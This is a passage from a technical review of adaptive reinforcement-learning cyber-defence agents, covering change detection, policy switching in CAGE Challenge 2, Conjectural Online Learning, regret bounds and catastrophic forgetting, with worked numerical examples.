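To measure false alarms, the researchers ran the monitor for 1,000 new episodes against each attacker it already knew. With the cutoff at zero, which flags only transitions never seen before, it raised an alarm in 15 episodes against Meander and one against B-line. At the next cutoff they tried, 0.00001, it raised alarms in all 1,000 episodes against Meander and 782 against B-line. This jump would make sense if the frequency is a share of all one million training transitions. A cutoff of 0.00001 would then flag any transition that occurred fewer than ten times, and most episodes evidently contain at least one.

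Samaddar and her co-authors therefore kept the cutoff at zero, which gives few false alarms but limits what the monitor can catch. An attacker that makes familiar moves in unusual proportions may never produce a new transition. CUSUM could detect such a change because it accumulates weak evidence, whereas this monitor checks each transition separately and carries no evidence forward. A running total of moderately rare transitions might combine the strengths of both, but the experiment did not include one.

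The main test used RedSwitch, the attacker that begins as Meander and turns into B-line. In the five episodes that the researchers plot in detail, the monitor raised an alarm on the step after the change. They give no overall detection rate, but across 1,000 episodes the complete system recorded between zero and two unfamiliar transitions per episode, so the monitor presumably missed the change in some episodes.

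After an alarm, the defender restores the affected machine to a known safe state and, on the next step, switches to the policy for the new attacker. In tests without the restoration, the alarms continued even after the defender had switched to the right policy, because the network was already in a state that neither model covered. For example, training a policy against B-line from the start of an episode does not expose it to a network that Meander has already half taken over.

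The researchers also removed the defender's B-line policy and model, making B-line an unknown opponent. The monitor still detected the change promptly, but then recorded far more unfamiliar transitions per episode. In the field, this difference could help show whether the agent has a suitable policy. It probably does if alarms subside after a switch, and probably doesn't if they continue.

### Switching to a policy already held

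Switching to a stored policy takes the least computation during an attack of any form of adaptation, because all the training happens beforehand and the agent only has to choose which policy to use.

CardiffUni makes that choice once per episode, between a policy trained against B-line and another trained against Meander. It watches the network for the first three steps, then applies its hand-written rule and keeps the chosen policy for the rest of the episode. The winner of the first CAGE challenge had a similar pair, but *Beyond CAGE* (2022) explains that a third trained policy chose between them.

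A single early choice is enough against scripts that never change. To cope with RedSwitch, Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees*, made the defender reconsider at every step. Their defender is organised as a behaviour tree, the same kind of structure that the later experiment used to reward an attacker. Here the tree controls the defender. At each step it runs through its branches in order:

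1. Check whether the attacker's strategy has changed, and if so select the matching policy.
2. Let that policy decide whether to investigate, place a decoy or remove the attacker.
3. Carry out the corresponding action on a particular machine.

The check in the first branch is a neural network that reads the last five observations and labels the attacker as Meander or B-line. The researchers trained it on 1,000 episodes in which the simulator supplied the correct label at every step. An evolving behaviour tree evolves only before deployment. The researchers found its layout with genetic programming, which repeatedly varies and recombines candidate designs and keeps the better ones. The resulting tree scored the same as one an expert built by hand.

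They compared three defenders over 1,000 episodes against RedSwitch, which changed its strategy at a random point between steps 10 and 30:

| Defender | Average score |
|---|---|
| CardiffUni, which chooses once | −32.03 |
| Behaviour tree with the learned check | −19.56 |
| Behaviour tree told the exact moment of the change | −17.84 |

The learned check reduced the penalty by 39%, nearly nine-tenths of the reduction possible with perfect knowledge. Late or mistaken recognition lost the defender only 1.72 points per episode. In this test, recognising the change was a fairly small problem once the defender had the right policies. But the network had trained on labelled examples of both strategies and could choose only between those two, so the test is weak evidence of how well it would recognise a change to any other strategy.

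In 2026 Samaddar and colleagues extended the tree to estimate what the attacker has just done. The defender never observes the attacker's action, but it has observations of the network from before and after, and a record of its own action. One neural network compresses the part of the change that the defender's action doesn't explain into a short code. A second reconstructs the later observation from the earlier one, the defender's action and the code, so the code must capture the attacker's contribution. Other networks learn to produce these codes and translate them into named actions and targets, using labels that only the simulator can provide.

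Without extra training on RedSwitch, the system named the right action and machine 83.8% of the time, compared with 95.3% for B-line and 77.7% for Meander. It identified the right subnet 95.9% of the time. The share of predictions with at least two of the 52 bits wrong rose from about 0.5% under Meander to 2.7% under RedSwitch. The researchers attribute the increase to unfamiliar conditions in the steps after the change. A sudden run of bad predictions could therefore be another sign that the opponent has changed.

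### When switching fails

A library of policies helps only if it contains one that suits the current attacker. When the 2026 tree has no learned model for that attacker, it activates a branch named "PolicyNotFound!", which records what happens so people can analyse it later. The earlier monitor is likewise meant to hand unfamiliar situations to experts. On a vehicle with a jammed radio, both leave the agent able to detect the problem but without a better response. Potteiger and his colleagues also note that switching methods assume fixed attacker capabilities, and CardiffUni failed even against trained attackers that had no new capabilities.

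Other attackers may resemble the wrong entry in the library. King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made "sleepy" versions of B-line and Meander that do nothing on about half of their turns but otherwise behave as before. CardiffUni mistook the sleepy Meander for B-line and chose the wrong policy. In the worst case its score fell by 1,982%, a penalty about 21 times as large, even though a slower attacker should be easier to stop. Its hand-written rule apparently distinguishes the scripts by something that depends on their speed.

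King and colleagues' own defender represents the network as a graph and uses one policy for every attacker. It did about as well as before or better against the sleepy versions, and in the original game its total penalty was only 5% higher than CardiffUni's (57.30 against 54.57). A defender that does nearly as well without having to identify the attacker weakens the case for relying on switching alone. A sensible compromise would be to use a broad policy by default and specialist policies for attackers that the agent recognises with confidence.

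An attacker could also imitate a familiar opponent until the agent adopts the policy for that opponent, and then do something else. RedSwitch gives a rough idea of the damage, although it changes at a random moment rather than the most harmful one. CardiffUni, which committed to its first choice, lost about 14 points more per episode than the defender that knew when the change came. Continual checking limits the damage from one deception but gives the attacker more chances to provoke a bad switch, and each bad switch causes a needless restoration. The agent can require more evidence before it switches, but it will then react later to a real change. Neither switching experiment trained an attacker to fool the selector, so the size of this risk is unknown.

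Finally, the opponent may not have changed. Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025), in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, point out that networks also change through failures and ordinary development. A software update may start new processes, open new connections or alter the format of a log. In the earlier notation, this changes P or O but not the attacker's behaviour, α. The monitor cannot distinguish these changes from a change in the attacker, because it has learned only which conditions usually follow which actions.

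Such alarms are still useful, because even a harmless change to the network can disable the defender. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (2024) reports that CardiffUni's performance dropped drastically when only the network's layout changed. King and colleagues shuffled the order in which the simulator lists the machines, without changing the attackers. The version of their defender that had coped with sleepy attackers fell to an average score of −1,950.72, close to the result of choosing actions at random. The scores of two other versions, designed to ignore the order of the list, changed by less than 2%. Switching to a policy for a different attacker would not have repaired the first version, because it was misidentifying the machines.

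Operators could reduce the confusion by telling the agent about planned maintenance, so that it expects some unfamiliar transitions on particular machines. The agent should still monitor those machines, because NotPetya reached Maersk inside a routine update to its tax software.

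## How can an agent revise its model of the attacker while responding?

An agent with no suitable stored policy can still work out a response by using a model of the attacker and the network to simulate the results of each action. The model will be partly wrong against a new opponent, so the agent has to correct it during the attack. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does both, called Conjectural Online Learning (COL). The paper's motivating example is NotPetya, which was misread early on. A COL defender keeps several candidate models, or conjectures, and a probability for each, so it doesn't commit to a single explanation.

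### One step of the method

The game in COL is much simpler than CAGE Challenge 2. Its state is the number of compromised servers. At each step the attacker either waits or tries to compromise another server, and the defender either waits or recovers the servers. Recovery resets the number to zero but interrupts service. The defender sees only alerts, while the attacker sees everything, including those alerts. Hammar and his co-authors make this pessimistic assumption partly because nobody generally knows what an attacker can see.

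Since the defender cannot observe the state, it keeps a **belief state**, which is a probability for each possible number of compromised servers. It might give 70% to none, 20% to one and 10% to two. It is also unsure of the game's parameters, written θ, such as the chance that an attack succeeds or how often ordinary clients trigger alerts. Finally, it does not know how many steps ahead the attacker plans. One step of COL goes as follows:

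1. The defender observes the latest alerts and updates the probability of every candidate θ and every candidate planning depth.
2. It draws one θ and one planning depth at random, according to those probabilities, and treats them as true for the rest of the step.
3. It updates its belief state under the drawn model.
4. It simulates the attacker's planning to predict what the attacker will do.
5. It simulates its own options against that attacker and takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

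The first step uses Bayes' rule. If ρ(θ) is the probability of a candidate before observation o, and b is the belief state, then

new ρ(θ) = ρ(θ) × P(o | θ, b) / (the sum of the same product over all candidates)

A candidate gains probability if it made the observation more likely than its rivals did.

The last step is a **rollout**. The defender starts with a simple base strategy, which in most of the experiments is to recover the servers when the probability of any compromise reaches 75%. For each available action, it runs many simulations of taking that action and then following the base strategy, and averages the costs. It can also try every sequence of its next few actions before switching to the base strategy, and the number of actions in each sequence is called the lookahead. The defender carries out only the first action of the best sequence, because the next alert may change the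 plan.

Treating the drawn model as true keeps the calculation manageable, since the defender simulates one model at a time. But the defender then places no value on actions that would mainly help identify the right model.

### Two alert tables

One of the experiments supplies numbers for a worked example. The defender considers two tables of how often clients and attackers trigger alerts:

| Alert | Client, first table | Attacker, first table | Client, second table | Attacker, second table |
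|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Medium priority | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| High priority | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Suppose 10% of traffic is hostile. Under the first table, 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 7.5% of traffic triggers high-priority alerts, and attackers account for 3 percentage points of that. The probability that such an alert comes from an attacker is therefore 3/7.5 = 0.40. Under the second table, 35% of traffic triggers high-priority alerts and attackers account for 8 points, so the probability falls to 0.23. Attackers trigger more high-priority alerts under the second table, but clients trigger so many more that each alert is weaker evidence of an attacker.

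The difference is large enough to change the response. In the paper's settings, the defender loses 1 for leaving one attacker alone or acting against a false alarm, and gains 1 for acting against a real intrusion. A defender that considers only these immediate gains and losses should therefore block a source when the probability that it is an attacker exceeds one third. It would block after a high-priority alert under the first table but not under the second.

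The same alert is also evidence about which table applies. If the two tables start out equally likely, one high-priority alert raises the probability of the second table to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.075) = 0.82, and a second alert, from unrelated traffic, raises it to 0.96. After the first alert, a defender that averaged over both tables would put the probability of an attacker at 0.26 and not block the source. COL instead draws one table according to its probability, so about 18% of the time it would draw the first table and block the source.

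### When none of the candidates is right

Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each candidate, so a model that starts at zero stays at zero however much evidence arrives for it. If the true model is not among the candidates, the defender's model is misspecified. Hammar and colleagues designed COL with this case in mind, and the method then settles on the candidates that fit best. They measure the misfit of a candidate by its discrepancy:

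K = the average of ln(P(o | true model) / P(o | candidate))

The average is over the observations that the true model produces. K is zero for a candidate that predicts them perfectly and grows as the predictions get worse.

In one simulation, every attack succeeded, but the defender considered only success rates from 0 to 80%, in steps of five percentage points. It came to assign most of its probability to the rates that fit best, as the theory predicts. An agent that estimates the success rate at 80% when it is 100% will probably still respond sensibly.

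High confidence in one candidate table shows only that the others fit worse, so the defender can make more serious mistakes when no candidate describes the attacker. Suppose a new attacker triggers alerts exactly as often as clients do under the first table, as a very stealthy exploit might. Neither table describes this attacker, but the first fits the overall traffic much better. Because the attacker adds so few alerts, the evidence for the first table over the second builds up about 20% faster than it would if the first table were true. The defender soon becomes almost certain of the first table and blocks every source of a high-priority alert, estimating a 0.40 chance that each is an attacker. The real chance is 0.10, so nine in ten of the sources it blocks are clients, while 95% of the hostile traffic triggers no high-priority alert.

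θ can cover changes in P (how the network responds) and O (what the defender observes). COL represents changes in α (the attacker's choices), mainly through the planning depth. COL assumes that the attacker starts from a known base strategy and wants to maximise the defender's cost. None of the candidates covers an attacker with a different aim or an action missing from the game.

A **Berk-Nash equilibrium** is a stable outcome for players with such imperfect models. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each side's strategy only has to be the best according to its own conjectures, within the limits of its planning. Those conjectures must fit its feedback as well as any of its candidates can, and the pattern of belief states must persist over time. Both sides' strategies can therefore be stable even when their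 conjectures are wrong. This could happen to the defender that blocks mostly clients, since nothing it observes favours its only other candidate conjecture. Hammar and colleagues prove that if COL's strategies and the pattern of its belief states converge, they converge to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. In a small example they give, however, the equilibrium is not unique and may not exist.

### Certainty and forgetting

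Even with the right candidates, a defender can be slow to notice a change. Suppose the first alert table is true and the defender starts from even odds. On average, each step adds 0.41 to the logarithm of the odds in favour of that table. After 50 steps the total is about 20, or odds of more than 700 million to one. If the second table then becomes true, each step subtracts 0.49 on average, so the defender needs about 42 steps to return to even odds. If the change came after 500 steps instead, it would need more than 400.

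CUSUM's floor at zero solves this problem. Ordinary Bayesian updating has no floor because it assumes that one candidate has been true all along, so it gives old evidence the same weight as new. With the 30-second steps that Hammar and his co-authors use to simulate client arrivals, the 42 steps would take 21 minutes, which is most of the time an average intruder needs to reach a second machine.

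One remedy is to discount old evidence. If the defender multiplies the logarithm of the odds by 0.9 before each update, the logarithm levels off at about 4.1, or odds of 60 to one, and returns to zero about 6 steps after the change. However, discounting gives chance events more influence. Starting from that level, three high-priority alerts in a row are enough to make the odds favour the second table, whereas the defender that kept 50 steps of evidence at full weight would need 14. Discounting also makes it easier for an attacker to manipulate the probabilities by deliberately triggering alerts.

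The defender could instead assume a small chance, say 1%, that the table has changed since the last step. Every candidate then keeps a probability of at least 0.01 going into each update, and recovery takes at most about nine steps on average. A third option is to reset the probabilities when a separate change detector raises an alarm. Someone has to choose a number in advance for each of these methods, much like the threshold in CUSUM. COL's update rule includes none of the methods. Discounting also doesn't help with a model that nobody listed, because a probability of zero stays zero under that rule too.

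### What the theorems guarantee

Hammar and colleagues prove that the probabilities eventually concentrate on the best-fitting candidates. For θ, the theorem requires the true parameters to stay the same, so it applies to a changing network only once the changes stop. In a simulation where the number of clients changed at every step, the probabilities did not converge. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, and the researchers leave guarantees for a limited number of observations to future work.

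Every observation that can occur must also be possible under at least one candidate. If new malware produced an observation that had zero probability under all of them, Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero. A designer could prevent this by giving every observation at least a tiny probability, but it would be more useful to treat such an event as an alarm, as Samaddar and her co-authors' monitor does with unfamiliar transitions.

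A second theorem concerns rollout. According to the defender's own conjectures, rollout never costs more than the base strategy. This comparison takes place inside the model, so it gives no protection against a model that is badly wrong. If the conjectures correctly predict the game for the length of the lookahead, there is also a bound on the remaining shortfall:

(rollout's gap from the best possible cost) ≤ 2gᴸ/(1 − g) × (the base strategy's gap)

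L is the lookahead, and g is the discount, which makes a cost count for less with each step of delay. The bound is informative only if the factor in it is below 1, since otherwise rollout could be further from the best cost than the base strategy and still satisfy the bound. With g = 0.9, the factor is 18 at a lookahead of one step and first drops below 1 at 29 steps. Even with only two actions per step, there are more than 500 million possible action sequences over 29 steps, before counting the different alerts that might arrive. The model would also have to predict all 29 steps correctly, which is difficult when the opponent has just changed.

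The simulations mostly used a discount of 0.99 and looked one step ahead, which makes the factor in the bound 198. Bringing it below 1 would take a lookahead of 528 steps. The bound describes the worst case, so the large factor does not make rollout a poor method, but any practical confidence in short lookaheads has to come from the experiments.

### What the experiments measured

The researchers built a digital twin, a running virtual copy of a network, with 64 virtual servers. The twin runs on an open-source platform that Hammar (2024) developed for the doctoral thesis *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*. They ran scans, password guessing and exploits on the twin and collected about 100,000 measurements of the resulting alerts. Most tests of COL took place in a simulation with 10 servers, which drew its alerts from these measurements.

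In the first test, the attacker planned one step ahead, and the defender had to decide whether it was planning one or two steps ahead. The defender's probabilities settled on the right answer after 5 steps. In the second, the defender had to decide whether 12 or 9 clients were using the network. The true number was 12 throughout, and the probabilities settled after 18 steps. Both tests had two candidates, one of them correct, and convergence was slower with more candidates. The defender also performed worse the further its conjecture was from the truth.

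The only comparison with a product took place on the twin. Snort is a widely used program that inspects network traffic and can block it according to fixed rules. Hammar and colleagues set up one version to block traffic that triggered high-priority alerts and another for medium-priority alerts. At step 50, they switched from the first alert table above to the second. According to the tables, a fixed rule that blocks all traffic triggering high-priority alerts would stop 5% of client traffic before the switch and 30% after it.

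COL and the high-priority version of Snort blocked the least client traffic, while COL and the medium-priority version blocked the most attacker traffic. COL therefore came close to combining the strengths of the two versions, and the researchers report that it adapted when the tables changed. But both tables were among its candidates from the start, so the experiment did not test misspecification. The attacker also chose its actions the same way throughout, attacking at every step. Only the number of alerts that each side's traffic triggered changed, and Snort's rules could not adjust to that change.

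The paper also compares how long different methods take to converge:

| Method | Candidate planning depths | Candidate θ | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| COL | 2 | 1 | 6.7 |
| COL | 4 | 1 | 39.1 |
| COL | 8 | 1 | 137.3 |
| COL | 1 | 2 | 12.9 |
| COL | 1 | 192 | 29.9 |
| COL | 4 | 192 | 194.6 |
| PPO, against a fixed attacker | – | – | 9.2 |
| Neural fictitious self-play | – | – | About 919 |
| Fictitious play | – | – | About 4,800 |

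The journal version, *Adaptive Security Response Strategies Through Conjectural Online Learning* (2025), repeats the claim that COL converges faster than current reinforcement learning. COL did converge faster than neural fictitious self-play, in which both sides learn by playing each other. But only its smallest configuration was faster than PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, which took 9.2 minutes to learn a response to a fixed attacker. PPO had an easier problem, because its opponent did not react, and PPO was designed for training beforehand. Hammar and colleagues themselves consider a direct comparison infeasible, because the methods compute different kinds of solution and rely on different assumptions about what the players know.

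Across the COL rows, going from 2 to 192 candidates for θ slightly more than doubled the time, while going from 2 to 8 planning depths multiplied it by 20. Planning depth probably has the larger effect because simulation time grows exponentially with how far ahead the attacker plans. It therefore seems practical to design an agent that considers many kinds of network, but not one that considers many planning depths for the attacker.

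A third comparison favours COL more clearly. When each side repeatedly used reinforcement learning to find its best response to the other, the defender's cost kept oscillating as the two sides cycled through the same strategies. With COL, the defender's cost was much steadier.

### Planning faster, and separating what changes

*Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to speed up planning by reducing the problem in two stages. Suppose a network has eight servers, each safe or compromised, which makes 256 states. The method first groups the servers into, say, two zones and records only whether each zone contains a compromised server, which leaves four states. It then rounds every belief over those four states to the nearest point on a grid. If the grid allows only the probabilities 0, 0.5 and 1, it has 10 points,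 compared with 32,896 for the original 256 states. A computer can calculate a base policy for all 10 points in advance.

Rounding does little harm if beliefs that round to the same grid point require similar responses and lead to similar costs. The error in the estimated cost is provably at most ε/(1 − g), where ε is the largest difference in the best achievable cost between two beliefs that round to the same point. In a test with four servers, grouping them into two zones instead of treating each server separately reduced performance by less than 6%.

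In operation, a particle filter estimates the current belief. It keeps a large number of guesses about the state, moves each one forward according to the model, and favours those that best fit the latest alerts. Rollout then improves on the base policy. The team found that rollout could adapt to a changed model in seconds on ordinary hardware, and that even a one-step lookahead sometimes cut the cost greatly. They attribute this to a result by Bertsekas, a member of the team, which shows that rollout performs a step of Newton's method and that this method converges very fast from a good starting point. If the base policy is already fairly good, rollout can therefore do far better than the worst-case bound, which is the same here as for COL.

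But this method cannot detect changes in the attacker's strategy. It assumes the strategy is fixed, so after a change, a person or another system has to supply an updated model. COL can update the model itself. *Online Incident Response Planning under Model Misspecification* (Hammar and Li, 2025) combines the two approaches, using Bayesian learning together with belief quantization, which rounds beliefs to a finite set. An agent could then revise its model and plan with it using less computation. It could still learn only from its existing set of candidate models, because quantization makes planning with each candidate faster but does not add new ones.

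Research from 2026 looks for better candidates or learns the model from data. *CyberWorld* (2026) separates the fixed mechanics of the network from the attacker's strategy, much as the earlier formula split T into α, P and O. It proves that when only the strategy changes, the probabilities of what happens next in the network change by no more than the strategy does. For example, if an attacker who used to scan first 90% of the time now does so 70% of the time, the probability of any outcome of that step changes by at most 20 percentage points. An agent could therefore keep its model of the network and relearn only the attacker's choices. Over ten such steps, however, the probability of a whole sequence of events could change by as much as 89 percentage points. The result assumes that the mechanics stay the same, so it does not cover a new exploit.

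To relearn the attacker's choices, an agent needs some evidence of what they were. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) learns one model of the network and another of the opponent on a live testbed, with three days of training on one graphics processor for each configuration. Its deployed policy uses only what a defender can observe, but training it to predict the opponent requires labels that identify the attacker's actions and targets. A testbed can supply these labels because the researchers control the attacker. An agent in the field could keep using the opponent model it was deployed with, but it could not correct that model in the same way.

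To deal with the lack of labels, *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) infers the sequence of attack steps from alerts and logs and checks it in a digital twin. The planner then uses this sequence to predict how recovery will go, choosing first which component to repair and then how to repair it. Unlike Bayes' rule alone, the check can reject an explanation even when it fits better than the alternatives. The twin must closely resemble the real network, and an agent on an isolated vehicle would have to carry the twin on board and have enough computing power to run it during the attack.

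## Can an agent learn by trial and error during an attack without forgetting old threats?

An agent that learns by trial and error can lower its estimate of an action after a bad result, without knowing why the action failed. In principle, it can therefore adjust to an attacker nobody imagined, whereas a defender that revises a model can choose only among explanations that somebody listed beforehand. But the agent has to make its mistakes on the network it is protecting, and what it learns may overwrite what it knew about earlier threats.

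### How fast the agent changes its mind

In Q-learning, Q(o, a) is the agent's estimate of the long-run reward for taking action a after observing o. After each action, the agent corrects the estimate:

new Q(o, a) = Q(o, a) + η × [r + g × max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent just received, o′ is the next observation, and max Q(o′, a′) is the estimate for the best action available at that point. As before, g is the discount. The step size η, between 0 and 1, sets how far one outcome moves the estimate.

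When the attacker changes, r reflects the new attacker immediately, but the term after it still depends on estimates the agent learned against the old one. The whole bracket is the prediction error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it now has reason to expect, and it usually jumps when the opponent changes. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) shows this with the roles reversed. A learning attacker's prediction error spiked each time the defence patched a flaw, then fell as the attacker reorganised its policy. The error stayed high when the defence kept re-hardening the system at random.

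The old estimates can delay learning a lot. Suppose a ten-step sequence begins with a bad decision and ends in a disruption. The first time this happens, the agent lowers only its estimate for the last step, because it had already updated the earlier ones using values that had not yet changed. The second time, it also lowers the estimate for the ninth step. The estimate for the original decision does not change until the tenth attack. Some versions of the method pass rewards back through a whole episode at once, which avoids the delay but makes each estimate noisier.

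If an action's consequences are immediate, the step size η alone determines how fast the agent adapts. Suppose the agent values isolating a suspect computer at 0.8 and diverting the malware to a honeypot at 0.2. The attacker then changes its methods, and isolation now earns −0.5 every time. With η fixed at 0.1, the estimate for isolation falls to 0.67, 0.55, 0.45, 0.35, 0.27 and 0.19, so the agent switches to the honeypot after 6 outcomes. If the agent used a plain average instead, and had already seen 1,000 outcomes averaging 0.8, it would need 858 new outcomes to switch. A plain average is the same update with a step size that shrinks as outcomes accumulate, so the first outcome after those 1,000 moves the estimate only about a thousandth of the way to −0.5.

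Six outcomes might be few enough for the NATO group's test, but they correct only one action in one situation. The 0.2 for the honeypot also dates from before the change and may be just as wrong.

A larger η lets the agent adapt faster but makes it less reliable. With η at 0.5, a single outcome makes the agent give up isolation in the example. Suppose instead that the attacker has not changed, and isolation gives a reward of 1 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise, which also averages 0.8. One failure would then take the estimate from 0.8 to −0.1, and the agent would drop a good action. With η at 0.1, the agent would drop isolation only after four failures in a row. An agent could keep η small and raise it only when a change detector is triggered, though it would then overreact to false alarms.

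### What experiments cost on a live network

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value stops learning about the others. Once it prefers the honeypot, it will never find out if isolation starts working again. It therefore has to explore, which means sometimes taking actions that look worse. A common rule is to choose an action at random on a small share of steps.

CAGE Challenge 2 gives the defender 145 actions, so trying each one once after a single kind of observation would take longer than the competition's longest episode. Each random action also uses a step in which the defender could have removed the attacker. On a real network, a needless restoration interrupts people's work, and a missed one lets the intrusion spread to more machines that the defender then has to restore.

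Huang, Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience*, divide the usual practice into training, testing and execution, and note that training uses an enormous amount of data. An agent that learns during an attack has to train, test and execute at the same time.

*FOE-Dreamer* gives some idea of the cost. Its defender learned on eight copies of an eight-machine network running real software, with simulated users whose sessions broke off whenever the defender isolated or rebooted a machine. The reward penalised both the attacker's progress and these interruptions. One of the two scripted attackers withdrew from a machine at the first sign of a decoy, and the other carried on if the target looked valuable enough. These are the average scores per episode:

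| Defender | Cautious attacker | Bold attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −178 | −285 |
| Acts at random | −152 | −242 |
| Follows expert-written rules | −138 | −88 |
| Rainbow, a standard learner, after three days | −102 | −76 |
| FOE-Dreamer after three days | −48 | −38 |

An untrained agent starts out acting more or less at random, so the second row suggests how much a defender would lose early in learning. That loss is several times the finished defender's and, against the bold attacker, nearly three times that of fixed rules. FOE-Dreamer learns efficiently because it practises mostly inside its own learned model of the network. Even so, its eight copies running for three days amount to 24 days of training on one network. The trained policy also alternated between isolating and rebooting machines before it could tell which attacker it faced, which disrupted users for no benefit.

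Finding out whether a change helped takes time too. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026) trained defenders for industrial control networks in simulation and used an emulated network only for the final tests. Testing one defender against one attacker for 20 episodes took about 17 hours.

An agent could limit the harm from trial and error by experimenting only with low-risk actions. In FOE-Dreamer's network, recording more detailed logs does not disrupt users, and in CAGE Challenge 2 placing a decoy carries no direct penalty. The agent would learn where to put decoys this way, but not when to shut down a server, the decision where a mistake matters most.

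### Regret, and what the guarantees cover

Regret measures how much reward an agent loses by having to learn. It is the total reward of a benchmark, usually the best single action in hindsight, minus the total reward the agent received. In the earlier example, each use of isolation after the change earned 0.7 less than the honeypot would have. The agent with the constant step therefore built up a regret of 4.2 over 6 outcomes, while the agent with the plain average built up about 600 over 858 outcomes.

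The simplest setting for studying regret is the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of K actions and sees the reward for that action only. Exp3, a standard algorithm for this problem, handles rewards that follow no fixed pattern. It keeps a weight for each action and chooses at random according to the weights. To update the weights, it divides the observed reward by the probability with which it chose that action. If it chooses an action one time in twenty, it multiplies the reward by twenty to make up for the rounds in which it didn't see that action's reward.

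If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a suitably tuned Exp3 has an expected regret of at most √(2TK ln K) after T steps with K possible actions. This holds even if an opponent who knows the algorithm sets the rewards, as long as the opponent cannot predict its random choices. With 4 actions and 1,000 steps, the bound is about 105, or a tenth of a point per step. With CAGE Challenge 2's 145 actions and 100 steps, the bound is 380, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 100 over 100 steps. The bound falls to a tenth of a point per step only after about 144,000 steps. A designer who wants a useful guarantee during an attack therefore has to limit the agent to a handful of actions.

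The benchmark is also weak when the opponent changes. Suppose one response earns 1 on each of the first 500 steps and 0 on the next 500, and another does the reverse. The best single response earns 500, so an agent that also earns 500 has no regret despite failing half the time. Other algorithms are measured against the best sequence of actions that switches at most S times. Their regret grows as √(SKT), ignoring constants and logarithms. This is useful if the attacker changes rarely. If it changes every ten steps, S grows in proportion to T, and the average regret per step may not approach zero.

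All of this assumes that the agent sees the true outcome of each action it takes. In this theory, "adversarial" means that an opponent chooses the rewards, but the agent still observes them accurately. If the agent counts an absence of alerts as success, the guarantee is only that it will learn to keep alerts low, even if a stealthy intruder remains undetected. Exp3's division also magnifies errors, so a mistaken result for an action chosen 5% of the time counts twentyfold. An attacker who can fake outcomes could exploit this.

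Bandit theory also leaves out the lasting consequences of actions. A restored server stays useful for many steps, and an attacker reacts to what the defender does, so the agent would have seen different rewards had it acted differently throughout. When both sides learn, the cycling that Hammar and colleagues observed can keep either from settling on a strategy. The regret limits are proved, but for a much simpler problem than defending a network.

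### Why learning one attacker can erase another

If an agent keeps a table with one value for every pair of observation and action, each update changes only the entry for what just happened. But, as McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, such tables cannot generalise to new situations and become unmanageable in large problems. Most defenders therefore use a neural network, in which the same weights help produce every output. Updating those weights for a new attacker can change the agent's responses to an old one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

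In *Knowledge Retention for Generic Reinforcement Learning Policies in Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Sylvester and de Lemos (2025) measured forgetting in CAGE Challenge 2. They trained a defender with PPO, the standard method also used in the comparison with COL, against one attacker for 600,000 steps and then against the other for 400,000. They trained in both orders, with and without simulated users, and repeated each training run ten times.

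They also tested a remedy that penalises the new policy for departing from a frozen copy of the old one. Let q be the probability that the new policy gives to an action, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. The penalty is

c × (q − 1 − ln q)

The part in brackets is zero when the two policies agree, 0.19 if the new policy halves the probability of an action, and 1.40 if it cuts the probability to a tenth. The constant c, which was 0.002 in the main tests, sets how strongly the old policy constrains the new one.

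| Order of training | Simulated users | Old attacker, ordinary retraining | Old attacker, with penalty | New attacker, ordinary | New attacker, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meander, then B-line | No | −25.92 to −46.28 | −27.94 to −23.31 | −18.16 | −21.45 |
| Meander, then B-line | Yes | −26.67 to −31.03 | −25.01 to −25.70 | −19.20 | −23.79 |
| B-line, then Meander | No | −18.04 to −37.11 | −12.57 to −21.73 | −20.84 | −27.07 |
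| B-line, then Meander | Yes | −24.89 to −70.01 | −24.56 to −31.23 | −29.99 | −28.15 |

The last row shows the worst case. After ordinary retraining on Meander, the defender's score against B-line fell from −24.89 to −70.01. This was worse than the −50.03 scored by a defender that had trained only on Meander and never encountered B-line.

With the penalty, the score fell only to −31.23. Sylvester and de Lemos report an average improvement of 22.11% across both attackers, but the four cases range from 1.5% to 40.6%. In three of the four, the penalty also left the defender 3 to 6 points worse against the new attacker. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the two sets of defenders trained on B-line without users already differed by about 5.5 points (−18.04 and −12.57) after the first stage of training, which doesn't use the penalty.

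The method needs no data from the old attacker, which would suit an isolated agent. However, the agent calculates the penalty on episodes against the new attacker, so nothing directly protects its responses to situations that only the old attacker produces. The right value of c also depends on the pair of attackers. When the researchers trained a defender first on a hybrid of the two scripts, then on B-line, then on Meander, its score against B-line fell from −20.94 to −37.39, and a larger c would have helped. An agent in the field cannot test itself against the old attacker, so it cannot easily tell when c is too small.

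The experiment also tests retraining rather than learning during an attack, because 400,000 steps would take 23 days at FOE-Dreamer's pace of one step every five seconds.

No one can yet predict how much an agent will forget when it learns to counter a particular new attacker. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have not quantified how forgetting depends on the similarity between tasks. Sylvester and de Lemos's results suggest that similarity would not be enough to predict it, because with users present, the defender lost about 4 points when it faced two attackers in one order and 45 when it faced them in the other.

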